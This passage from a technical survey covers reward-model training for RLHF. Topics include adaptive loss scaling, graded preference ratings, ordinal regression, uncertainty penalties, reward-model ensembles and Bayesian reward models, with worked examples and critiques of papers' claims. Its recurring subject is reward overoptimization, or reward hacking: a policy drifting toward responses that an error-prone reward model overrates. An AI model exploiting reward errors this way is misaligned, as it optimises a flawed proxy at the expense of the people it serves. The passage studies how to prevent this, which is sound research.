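The method defines each pair's loss through a small worst-case problem. For a pair with margin D, an imaginary opponent picks a number p between 0 and 1 to make this expression as large as possible:

-p × D - tau0 × KL(p), subject to KL(p) ≤ rho0

Here KL(p) = log 2 + p log p + (1 - p) log(1 - p), which is the KL divergence of the probabilities (p, 1 - p) from an even split. The constants tau0 and rho0 are the same for every pair. The pair's loss is the largest value the opponent can reach. The opponent's best p is the pair's weight in training, because a small rise in D lowers the loss by p times that rise. Without the constraint and with tau0 = 1, the best p is 1 - s(D) and the loss is the plain loss minus log 2. The constraint keeps the weight from moving too far from one half.

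Attaching a Lagrange multiplier lambda to the constraint gives

-p × D - tau0 × KL(p) - lambda × (KL(p) - rho0)

Write tau for tau0 + lambda. The derivative with respect to p is -D - tau × log(p/(1 - p)), which is zero when p = s(-D/tau). Substituting this value and dropping a constant leaves the adaptive loss:

-tau × log s(D/tau) + rho × tau, where rho = rho0 - log 2

Training minimises this objective over both tau and the rewards. A multiplier cannot be negative, so tau is at least tau0. Hong, Li and colleagues also cap tau at tau_max, because it could otherwise grow without limit on a clear preference.

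Finding tau takes little compute, because the loss is convex in tau and each pair has only one tau. The predicted preference q = s(D/tau) has entropy h = -q log q - (1 - q) log(1 - q). The first derivative of the loss with respect to tau is h + rho, and the second is D² × q × (1 - q)/tau³. Each Newton step divides the first derivative by the second and subtracts the result from tau, then moves tau back inside its bounds if necessary. With a margin of 3 and rho at -0.5, three steps from a starting value of 1 give 1.76, 2.09 and 2.16, the last of which is the best value to two decimal places. The researchers used three steps in their robot experiments and five for language models.

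### When the true preference is known

Suppose a share q of people prefer response A to response B, and there are enough labels to establish it. Hong, Li and colleagues prove that the best margin is then tau × log(q/(1 - q)), where tau is at its lower bound if the entropy of the true preference is above -rho and at its upper bound if the entropy is below -rho. With tau between 0.1 and 5 and rho at -0.5, tau switches from the lower bound to the upper when about 80% of people prefer the same response.

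| True preference | tau | Adaptive margin | Plain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 79% | 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| 81% | 5 | 7.25 | 1.45 |
| 95% | 5 | 14.7 | 2.94 |

The method shrinks the margins for weak preferences to a tenth of their unscaled size and multiplies those for strong preferences by five. The margin grows more than fiftyfold between a 79% preference and an 81% preference, although the two would be indistinguishable in most datasets. A variant with a quadratic term, rho0 × tau², removes this jump and the need for an upper bound. With rho0 = 0.1, it gives margins of 1.19 at 79% and 1.50 at 81%.

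### When there is only one label

A training program has only labels, not true preferences, and it sets tau for each label from the current margin. With the same settings, the best tau is the absolute value of D divided by 1.39, as long as this lies within the bounds. With that tau, the loss falls linearly as D rises, by 0.2 per unit between margins of 0.14 and 6.9, and by 0.8 per unit between -6.9 and -0.14, where the model orders the pair wrongly.

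| Margin D | tau | Weight under the plain loss | Weight under the adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| -5 | 3.6 | 0.993 | 0.80 |
| -1 | 0.72 | 0.731 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.269 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 0.007 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 5 | less than 0.001 | 0.12 |

Tau measures how far apart the model already scores the two responses, so it is as large when the model confidently ranks them wrongly as when it confidently ranks them correctly. Tau can reflect the true strength of a preference only if the score differences already do.

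When a pair has many labels and a share q of them favours A, those labels push A's margin up with a force of 0.2 × q, and the others push it down with a force of 0.8 × (1 - q). The two forces balance when q is 80%, which is why the switch comes there. When a pair has a single label, only the labels on similar pairs push back. The best margin is then infinite, as it is under the plain loss, but training moves towards it much faster. In the earlier example, where the margin grows at a rate equal to its weight, it reaches 6.9 after 1,000 units of time under the plain loss and after about 34 under the adaptive loss.

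### Results on simulated robots

Hong, Li and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, three simulated robots that also appeared in the R3M experiments. A program compared single moments of a robot's behaviour and always labelled the one with the higher true reward as preferred. The researchers then trained a small reward network and a policy, with ten random seeds.

Settings such as the learning rate were chosen in two ways. One was to pick the settings whose policy earned the highest true return. The other was to pick those whose reward model predicted held-out preferences most accurately, which is closer to what a developer can do when the true reward is unknown.

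| Robot | Settings chosen by | Return, plain | Return, adaptive | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | return | 2,724 | 2,875 | 89.1% | 89.5% |
| HalfCheetah | accuracy | 2,621 | 2,865 | 89.4% | 90.8% |
| Ant | return | 2,918 | 3,177 | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| Ant | accuracy | 2,751 | 3,009 | 87.9% | 89.2% |
| Hopper | return | 1,325 | 1,692 | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| Hopper | accuracy | 745 | 1,135 | 93.2% | 93.3% |

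The adaptive loss gave a higher return in every row. For Hopper, choosing the reward model by accuracy reduced the return by 44% under the plain loss and 33% under the adaptive one, although accuracy rose in both cases. Accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. Hong, Li and colleagues say their method makes accuracy a better guide, but the evidence is mixed. On Ant, the reduction was between 5% and 6% under both losses. In a second set of experiments, with clips of 25 steps, the adaptive loss again gave higher returns throughout, but on HalfCheetah choosing by accuracy reduced the return by 3.0% under the adaptive loss, against 0.4% under the plain loss.

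These gains are hard to attribute to different strengths of preference. The labels had no randomness, so the true preference probability was 100% in every comparison, and under the researchers' proposition every scale (tau) would be at its upper bound. On the Ant task, only about 60% of the scales ended there, while about 10% ended at the lower bound. The scales did rise with the true difference in reward, presumably because the network's margins did too.

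The settings that gave the best returns are also evidence against large margins as the explanation. For Ant and Hopper, the search selected an upper bound of 1, so the method never stretched a margin. It also selected a rho0 of 0.1, which gives the adaptive loss the same gradient as the plain loss for every margin above 0.94 in absolute value. On Hopper, both losses used the same learning rate and number of epochs, so the benefit must come from how the method treats pairs with small margins, or from chance. The search also covered six times as many combinations of settings for the adaptive loss, which favours it when settings are chosen by final return.

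### Whether large margins are a problem

Most penalties in earlier sections keep margins small, but adaptive scaling can enlarge them. With the KL penalty's beta at 0.1, a 95% preference multiplies the odds of the preferred response under the best policy by e^29 with the plain margin and by e^147 with the adaptive one.

Part of this conflict is only about scale. If a developer also raises beta fivefold, the 95% preference has the same effect on the policy as before, and the 60% preference has a fiftieth of its former effect. With this change, the method strongly shrinks the effect of doubtful pairs, as a useful regulariser should. The robot experiments could not test the overall scale, because their policies maximised only the reward, and multiplying every reward by the same number does not change which policy is best.

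A single label doesn't show which pairs are doubtful. If a network memorises a wrong label, the pair's margin grows, tau grows with it, and the adaptive loss keeps increasing the margin when the plain loss would almost have stopped. In one pair of summaries from the researchers' DPO experiments, the rejected summary repeatedly uses the word "obnoxiously". Plain DPO learned a reward difference of 1.13 for this pair and the adaptive version learned 30.4, though the two figures may be on different scales because the adaptive version absorbs beta into tau. A large margin is harmless when the label is so plainly right, but to know whether this is true of other pairs, a developer needs evidence about preference strength from outside the fit.

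### Ratings of strength

Labellers can supply that evidence by saying whether the chosen response is slightly better, better or much better. The developers of Llama 2 used such ratings to set a margin term m, which they subtracted inside the logistic function:

-log s(D - m)

Although m is also called a margin, the developer fixes it in advance, whereas the model learns the margin D. The loss stays high until D is well above m, so a larger m increases the estimated D, which is the opposite effect to shrinkage. If eight of ten people prefer A to B, the estimated D is 1.39 without a margin term, 2.15 if every rating has an m of 1, and 4.10 if every rating has an m of 3.

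*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) moved m outside the logarithm, making the loss -m × log s(D). This has the same effect as repeating the pair m times. If eight people find A much better (m = 3) and two find B slightly better (m = 1), the weighted count is 24 to 2 and the margin is log 12, or 2.48. If all ten ratings are equally strong, the margin stays at 1.39.

Soft labels turn each rating into a probability q and apply label smoothing with epsilon set to 1 - q. The best margin is log(q/(1 - q)), which is finite even for a single label. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where q is 95% for "significantly better" and 75% for "slightly better".

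The table compares the three methods for one "slightly better" label and one "significantly better" label, with m set to 1 and 3. The weights are for a margin of 2.

| Loss | Best margin, slight | Best margin, strong | Weight, slight | Weight, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | infinite | infinite | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin term | infinite | infinite | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Weighted pairs | infinite | infinite | 0.12 | 0.36 |
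| Soft labels | 1.10 | 2.94 | -0.13 | 0.07 |

Only soft labels limit the reward. Under the other two methods, the ratings only change how hard training pushes each pair.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the plain loss, the margin term and pair weighting on about 6,800 pairs with human ratings. They trained reward models from either Llama 3.1 70B or a version they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

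| Loss | From the language model | From the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin term | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Weighted pairs | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The helpfulness model scored 93.0% before any training on comparisons, so only training on weighted pairs improved on that score. Rewards could still be large with weighting. The team's best model, which also had a final step extrapolating the change in its parameters, gave rewards between -33.5 and 2.7 on the benchmark.

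People find preference strength hard to rate consistently. Three to five annotators rated most pairs, and their agreement on direction and strength together was moderate, at 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers raised it to 0.878 by averaging the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropping pairs where those three differed widely or averaged close to zero. This removed many of the nearly tied pairs, where information about strength should matter most.

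The numbers attached to the ratings are also arbitrary. *HelpSteer2-Preference* weights a "much better" label three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses weights of 1, 3 and 10. It calls its loss "Bradley-Terry with margin", although the weights multiply the loss rather than adding a margin. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, take the square root of the rated strength, which makes the differences smaller.

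### Strength estimated by other models

Most existing datasets have no ratings. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) estimate strength by training ten reward models on the same data in different random orders and averaging their margins for each pair. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF training data, this average, mu, was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, so on average the models scored the rejected response higher even after training on the label. In one such pair, where the prompt was a question about how to study efficiently for a test, the labeller had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice, and mu was -5.86.

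To check the estimates, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation data, then sorted the pairs by mu into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of pairs in the group with the lowest mu, 54.4% in the group with mu nearest zero and 95.6% in the group with the highest. They also divided the training data into tenths by mu and trained a reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, but reversing those labels made them about as good as models trained on ordinary data. The model trained on the highest tenth was not the best. Its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, which suggests overfitting.

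The paper uses mu as a margin term, which it calls an adaptive margin. The printed formula, presumably by mistake, puts mu outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training. The paper also uses mu to set a soft label, q = s(mu). The best margin for a soft label is log(q/(1 - q)), which here equals mu, so the new model learns to reproduce the average margin of the other ten, including the reversed preference when mu is negative.

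Such soft labels give every pair a finite target, but the target can still be extreme if the ten models strongly prefer one response. For a refusal to give out a singer's home address, mu was 9.16, or odds of about 9,500 to one. On HH-RLHF, accuracy on held-out pairs peaked at about 4,500 steps with the plain loss and then fell. The soft labels prevented this decline, while the adaptive margin only reduced it. Like the two models in CRM, the ten models will share any error that is common in the labels.

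Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, predict how much people would disagree. They ask Llama 3 70B to judge each pair ten times, with some randomness, and set the margin term to

m = |number of votes for one response - 5| / 5

A unanimous vote gives m = 1, a vote of eight to two gives 0.6 and an even split gives 0. This does not shrink anything, although the paper calls it regularisation. An evenly split pair has a single human label and gets the plain loss, so no finite margin minimises its loss, and the other pairs get an extra push. The absolute value also discards the direction of the vote, so if all ten judgements contradict the human label, m is still 1 and training pushes harder towards that label.

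For the test, three annotators read 150 pairs of responses from six datasets and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The researchers measured how well a reward model's predictions correlated with the average estimate.

| Test pairs | Number | Plain loss | With margin term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with several good answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| Prompts with one correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.799 |
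| Datasets used in training | 100 | 0.734 | 0.749 |
| Other datasets | 50 | 0.377 | 0.488 |

The improvement appears on subjective prompts and unfamiliar data, as the researchers hoped. But much of it comes from 25 pairs in PRISM, where the correlation rose from 0.472 to 0.658. On 25 pairs from another dataset, the correlation fell from 0.677 to 0.637. With samples this small, either change could be due to chance. Another limitation is that ten answers from one language model show how uncertain that model is, which may differ from how much people disagree.

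### Learning the thresholds between ratings

Afsharrad and colleagues fit an ordinal regression, a standard model for ordered categories, so that they don't have to choose numbers for the ratings. In this model, a labeller perceives the margin D plus a random error and reports the category in which the result falls. For ratings from -3 to 3, three positive thresholds and their negatives separate the categories. The probability of the top rating is s(D - t3), where t3 is the highest threshold, and the probability of a rating of 1 is s(t2 - D) - s(t1 - D).

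Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the margin is 2. The model then predicts a rating of 3 for 27% of labels, 2 for 35%, 1 for 20% and 0 for 11%, with the remaining 8% favouring the other response. The margin that best fits a single rating of 1 is finite, because too large a margin would make stronger ratings more likely. It is 1, halfway between that rating's two thresholds.

A finite estimate may not exist once the thresholds are free to move. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls in its correct category, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above one lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. This is the ordinal version of separation. They therefore add lambda times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss, which fixes the scale without penalising the rewards directly. This does not quite ensure a finite solution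 for a flexible network, although they say it does, because a pair with the top rating has no upper threshold and its loss keeps falling as D grows.

In practice, the penalty controlled the rewards. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human ratings, with lambda at 0, 0.1 and 1. Without the penalty, thresholds and rewards grew throughout training. With either positive value, rewards on the evaluation data settled between about 0 and 2 for chosen responses and between -1 and -2 for rejected ones. At a lambda of 0.1, the thresholds moved in sudden steps between stable periods, and the researchers excluded models saved during these steps because their rewards were unreliable.

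The method was compared with the three simpler uses of ratings by training three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets. These are the average accuracies over the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin term | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weighted pairs | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |

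Ordinal regression scored highest on average, but it was the best method tested in only three of the six combinations on RewardBench and four of the six on RM-Bench. Each result comes from a single random seed. Soft labels did worst, even though they are the only one of the three simpler methods that limits the reward.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that ordinal regression makes milder mistakes. When it ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the two rewards differed by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for a model trained with the plain loss. This comparison is misleading because dividing all of the plain model's rewards by eight would shrink its errors to about the same size without changing any rankings. A fair test would compare each model's margins on the pairs it ranks wrongly with its margins on the pairs it ranks correctly. The drop in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, is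 better evidence because it does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

### Noise in the ratings

To test the ordinal model on unreliable ratings, Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted a share of the training labels in HelpSteer2. In one test they moved each affected rating up or down by one level, and in the other they replaced it with a random rating. The first row shows the result with no added noise.

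| Share of ratings corrupted | RewardBench, moved one level | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, moved one level | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% |

Moving every rating by one level hardly affected accuracy. The researchers credit the learned thresholds, but a simpler explanation is that a one-level move can never reverse a preference. It can turn a slight preference into a tie, but the labels still show which response is better. Both benchmarks measure only the order of responses, so this kind of noise would barely affect the scores.

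A random rating reverses a preference three times in seven, so randomising half the ratings reverses about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties. This lowered RewardBench accuracy by 8.6 points. With 25% of the ratings randomised, accuracy matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench, although the researchers describe performance at that level as matching the baseline. A difference of that size may be chance, since moving all the ratings by one level gave a score 3.8 points higher than moving three-quarters of them. The experiment did not include the other losses, so it cannot show whether ordinal regression handles noisy ratings better than a margin term or weighted pairs.

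## Penalising rewards that the data leave uncertain

The methods described so far mostly improve the fit on labelled pairs. During policy training, the reward model must also score responses unlike any in the data. Even a few errors on these responses can do disproportionate harm, because the policy moves towards high scores whether or not they are accurate.

Suppose a prompt has 100 possible responses. Ninety have a true reward of 0, and the data cover them well, so the errors in their estimated rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten have a true reward of -1, but the data barely cover them, so their errors have a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent and normal, the response with the highest estimate is one of the ten worse ones about 95% of the time, with an estimated reward of around 2. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the highest produces an overestimate.

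A KL penalty on the policy reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. An error in the reward multiplies a response's odds under the best policy by exp(error/beta). For normal errors with variance v, this factor averages exp(v/(2 × beta²)). With beta at 1, the average is 1.005 for the well-covered responses and 7.4 for the others.

Researchers usually lower a reward where it is uncertain, an approach they call pessimism. Liu, Shi and Sun write the general form as r minus lambda times an uncertainty score, where r is the estimated reward and lambda sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary reward model returns only a single number for each response, so the uncertainty score must be estimated separately.

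### Scoring a policy by the worst plausible reward

For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues derive the uncertainty score from the comparisons themselves. They first build a confidence set around the maximum likelihood estimate w_hat, containing every weight vector w for which

(w - w_hat)ᵀ M (w - w_hat) ≤ f²

The matrix M is the average of z zᵀ over the training pairs, where z is a pair's feature difference, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix to make M invertible. The radius f comes from the error bound for the linear fit and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs. The set is narrow in directions that many pairs cover and wide in the others.

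They then score each policy by the lowest average reward that any w in the set gives it, and choose the policy with the highest score. Ignoring the separate limit on the size of w, this lowest value is

w_hat · u - f × √(uᵀ M⁻¹ u)

where u is the policy's average feature vector minus a reference vector v. Without v, the overall level of the rewards, which comparisons cannot determine, could make the penalty enormous. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

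Suppose labellers compare responses A and B only with a reference response R. A wins 75 of 100 comparisons and B wins 4 of 5. The estimated margins over R are log 3 = 1.10 for A and log 4 = 1.39 for B, so B ranks higher under the plain fit. If each response has its own free reward and v is R's feature vector, the penalty is c divided by the square root of the response's number of comparisons, where c is f times the square root of 105, the total number of pairs. With c = 2, A scores 1.10 - 0.20 = 0.90 and B scores 1.39 - 0.89 = 0.49, so A ranks higher. B would still rank higher if c were below 0.83. A policy that chooses B about 12% of the time and A otherwise scores slightly higher than A alone, because no single w in the set gives both responses their lowest possible rewards.

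If the true weights lie in the set, no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value, and the pessimistic value of the truly best policy is below its true value by at most twice its penalty. The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value, so its true value is also below the best policy's by at most that amount. The bound does not depend on errors on other policies, so the data need to cover only good responses. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant factor, no method has a better worst-case guarantee.

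Confidence sets are much rougher for neural networks, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with them. A developer can treat the last layer's features as fixed and apply the linear formula. But the network learned those features from the same limited data, and a response that it scores wrongly may still have ordinary features. The uncertainty score may not have to be exact, though. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts such a score when choosing the best of N responses, and requires only that the score be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones.

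### Adding the best policy's value to the fitting loss

A penalty can replace the confidence set, much as it can replace a bound on the size of the rewards. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, imagine an opponent who picks the reward function after seeing the policy. The opponent wants the policy to score badly but also has to fit the labels, so it minimises

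L(r) + eta × [average r under the policy - average r under a baseline - beta × KL(pi, pi0)]

where L is the average Bradley-Terry loss and eta sets how much fit the opponent will give up for a lower reward. The baseline is a second source of responses and has the same purpose as v in the linear formula. The developer chooses the policy for which the opponent's minimum is highest.

Under some conditions the order of the two choices makes no difference, and the problem becomes a single penalised fit:

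minimise over r: L(r) + eta × [value of the best policy under r - average r under the baseline]

The value of the best policy, after subtracting the KL penalty, is beta times the average of log Z(x). Its derivative with respect to a response's reward is the probability that the best policy gives to that response. Penalising this value therefore lowers rewards most strongly for the responses that the policy would choose most often. The fitting loss counteracts this when many labels support a high reward, but a response that nobody has compared with anything can keep a high reward only through its resemblance to other responses.

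The formula for the best policy simplifies this further. For a baseline response y, it gives

beta × log Z(x) - r(x, y) = -beta × log(pi(y|x)/pi0(y|x))

The starting model pi0 is fixed, so the penalised fit amounts to the DPO loss plus eta × beta times the average of -log pi(y|x) over the baseline responses. If the baseline is the chosen responses in the dataset, the extra term is the ordinary supervised loss for training a language model to produce them. Yang and colleagues derived their text-generation losses for GRM by a similar argument. If the baseline is the starting model's own responses, the term penalises the policy for making any of them much less likely.

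Liu, Lu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset contains one label, which marks a as preferred to b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has probability zero, but it doesn't determine how to divide the rest between a and c, so a policy that produces c half the time also minimises it. Adding the supervised term moves all the probability to a. But the term doesn't shrink the margin between a and b, and if the label were wrong, it would reinforce the mistake.

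The theory behind this result assumes that:

- the true reward is one of the candidates, and all candidate rewards lie between 0 and some limit R
- if a candidate's margins are nearly right on the training pairs, it is also nearly right about the average difference in reward between the baseline and the policy that serves as the standard of comparison
- the set of candidates is compact, and the objective is convex in r or close enough to it for the two choices to change places, which holds for linear rewards but not for neural networks in general
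- the policy can take any form, as long as it uses only responses that the starting model can produce

With n pairs, the shortfall from the comparison policy is then of order 1/√n. The bound includes a factor of (1 + e^R)², which is about 22,300 when R is 5. The weight on the supervised term, eta × beta, also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n in the theorem, so the theory is of little use for choosing that weight on a real dataset.

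### When one label misleads the policy

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, show that a KL penalty can fail to guard against uncertain rewards, although it is sometimes described as a form of pessimism because it keeps the policy near responses that the starting model would give. In their example, the data cover the best of three responses well, but a poor response appears in only one comparison. If its true reward is 1 lower than its opponent's, it still has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, the fitted policy may give it a high probability.

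They prove that there are problems of this kind, with true rewards between 0 and 1, in which DPO and IPO lose more than 0.15 of the attainable reward with probability at least about 10%. This holds for any number of pairs above one and any strength of KL penalty, even though the best policy is a limited distance from the starting model. The proof relies on allowing the compared responses to come from other models. If the starting model had written them, staying close to it would also mean staying close to the data.

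### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of separately trained reward models, and their disagreement about a response can serve as a measure of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) considers three ways of combining the models' scores. The average isn't conservative, because one model's large overestimate can raise it. The lowest score is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the reward. The third option is the average minus a multiple of the scores' variance.

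Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

effective reward = -beta × log(average over members of exp(-r/beta))

Suppose three members give a response scores of 2, 2 and -1. The average is 1, the variance is 2 and the lowest score is -1.

| beta | Effective reward | Average minus variance/(2 × beta) |
|---|---|---|
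| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | -0.89 | -9.00 |

The effective reward approaches the average as beta grows and the lowest score as beta shrinks. The variance rule approximates this reward well when the disagreement is small compared with beta. At a beta of 0.1, the rule gives the response a reward of -9, far below any member's score.

Training several large reward models takes substantial computing resources. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, reduce these demands with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network and trains small matrices added to its layers. For Llama 2 7B, an ensemble of five requires training only 1.25% as many parameters as the full model has. They penalise uncertainty by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of the members' rewards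 from the average reward.

The members were too alike because they share a frozen network and learn only small changes to it. To make them more diverse, Zhai and colleagues add a training term that favours a larger ratio of nuclear norm to overall size in the members' stacked matrices. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and for a given size it is larger when the rows point in different directions. The ratio is 1 for two identical rows of length 1 and rises to 1.41 if the rows are perpendicular.

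On Anthropic's helpfulness data, accuracy was 68.5% for a single fully trained Llama 2 7B model, 71.0% for the ordinary LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for the diverse one. On summaries, with a much smaller model, accuracy rose only from 69.4% to 69.7%, with or without the diversity term. The term had more effect on the uncertainty score, which kept rising as the policy moved away from the starting model. Without the term, the score rose quickly early in policy training and then barely differed between good responses and over-optimised ones.

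Even diverse ensemble members, like the two models in CRM, share any error that is common in the labels. Suppose labellers favour long responses, and all five members overrate a rambling answer by about 3, with scores that differ by only 0.2. Subtracting the standard deviation then removes only about 0.2 of the error. Using the lowest score also fails, because every member overrates the answer. Eisenstein and colleagues made members more varied by training them from different pretraining runs, but used the same labels for all of them. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues that even LoRA ensembles take too many computing resources, and seeks an uncertainty score that a developer can compute from a single trained model.

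### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model learns a distribution instead of one number. Its loss is usually the ordinary loss averaged over that distribution, plus a KL term like InfoRM's, which grows as the distribution moves away from a prior. Three such models with quite different priors appeared in 2026.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the distribution on the preference probability itself. Their model, ICRM, reads N example comparisons along with the pair it has to judge, so a developer can change its standards without retraining it. It gives each response a utility and a confidence score. From these it constructs a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for probabilities, whose mean is the logistic function of the difference in utility. The loss is

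average of -log(preference probability) + (lambda/N) × KL(Beta distribution, uniform distribution)

The KL term keeps the predicted preference below 100%. Hong, Tang and Wang prove that, for N examples, the best mean is (1 + k)/(2 + k), where k = N/lambda. This is the same as the prediction from k wins in k comparisons plus one invented win for each side. At lambda = 0.1, the value they use in their main tests, the limit is 91.7% with one example and 98.8% with eight.

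This limit applies to the training label and doesn't measure how strong the evidence is about a particular pair. The examples come from other prompts, yet eight of them raise the permitted confidence as if they were extra wins for the chosen response. Like the other penalties that apply to every label, the shrinkage doesn't fade as labels accumulate. If 80% of people prefer a response and the model has one example, its prediction approaches 75% as the number of labels grows.

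In an ablation, the researchers trained on the same examples with and without the KL term, then reversed a share of the examples at test time. They measured the gap between the share of examples reversed and the share of test pairs on which the model followed the reversed preference. With 32 examples, the average gap was 0.26 for the plain loss, 0.25 for ICRM without the KL term and 0.10 for the full method. The improvement therefore comes from the KL penalty rather than from the Beta distribution alone.

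*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM). The reward is a sum over factors, each with an activation specific to the response and a weight shared by all responses. Activations and weights are non-negative and have Gamma priors, which can favour values near zero. The loss includes one KL term for the activations and another for the weights. These terms are meant to stop the reward from depending on many weak cues, such as length or formatting.

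There is some evidence that they do. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 with the plain loss to 0.123 with BNRM. On RewardBench, BNRM trained on 1,000 pairs matched a model trained with the plain loss on 20,000.

In *VRM*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) separate the importance of different objectives from the content of a response. Their variational reward model (VRM) infers objective weights from the prompt, with a Dirichlet prior (a distribution over proportions that add up to one). It also infers features from the prompt and response, with a standard normal prior. The loss adds a KL term for the weights, which discourages weights far from the prior's proportions. It also adds a KL term for each response's features, which limits how much information the features can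 carry about that response, as the bottleneck in InfoRM does. Another term trains the weights to match ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, although removing it hardly changed accuracy.

The next table compares each model's accuracy with that of a reward model without the prior.

| Model and training | Test | Without the prior | With the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRM, 64 examples to read | RM-Bench | 70.2% | 70.8% |
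| BNRM, Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | RewardBench | 64.5% | 72.5% |
| BNRM, Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | RewardBench | 68.2% | 73.2% |
| BNRM, from a strong 8B reward model | RewardBench | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| VRM, Qwen3 4B | UltraFeedback-Cleaned | 89.0% | 92.4% |
| VRM, Qwen3 4B | RewardBench, safety | 76.7% | 85.4% |

ICRM scored only 60.5% with one example, so its advantage is its ability to adapt rather than higher overall accuracy. BNRM's gains are large for a small model. An ensemble of that size reached only 65.2% on 40,000 pairs and 67.0% on 400,000, while InfoRM came much closer to BNRM, with 71.2% and 72.7%. This suggests that limiting what the reward can depend on matters more here than averaging several models. The gain for the 8B model may come partly from the extra training, since it is measured against the same model before that training.

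VRM's results table labels 92.4% as a RewardBench total, but the text gives it as the UltraFeedback-Cleaned score. The text is probably right, because no single weighting of the four RewardBench categories gives every method's printed total. UltraFeedback-Cleaned is a subset of the dataset used for training, so the RewardBench scores are better evidence of how VRM handles unfamiliar data. VRM improved the scores in all four categories, most in safety.

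Liu, Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on VRM's error rate, but it is weaker than they suggest. The bound sums the KL terms over all training pairs and divides by about twice the number of pairs, so this part doesn't shrink as the data grow. If the terms average 2 per pair, the bound exceeds 100%.

These priors make the reward model simpler or less extreme, which may reduce errors on unfamiliar responses. But pessimism requires the learned distribution to widen where data are scarce, and nothing in the losses ensures that it does. A developer who wants to subtract uncertainty from the reward still has to check that the model is more uncertain about unfamiliar responses.

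### When caution costs too much

Pessimism can also stop a policy from improving. In the example with A and B, any c above 11 brings both scores below zero. The reference response always scores zero, so the policy would choose it, even though A beat it in 75 of 100 comparisons. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may be too conservative about good responses that differ only a little from the training data.

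DPO can even make a good starting model worse. Suppose the model already favours an excellent response that appears in one comparison and loses by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO can then lose more than 0.1 of the attainable reward, with a probability of at least about 10%, and that adding the supervised loss on chosen responses doesn't prevent this, whatever its weight. The usual guarantees don't rule this out, because they ensure only that the trained policy matches the best one the data cover. Rashidinejad and Tian propose adjusting the labels during training so that untrustworthy pairs stop changing the model, which preserves more of what it already does well.

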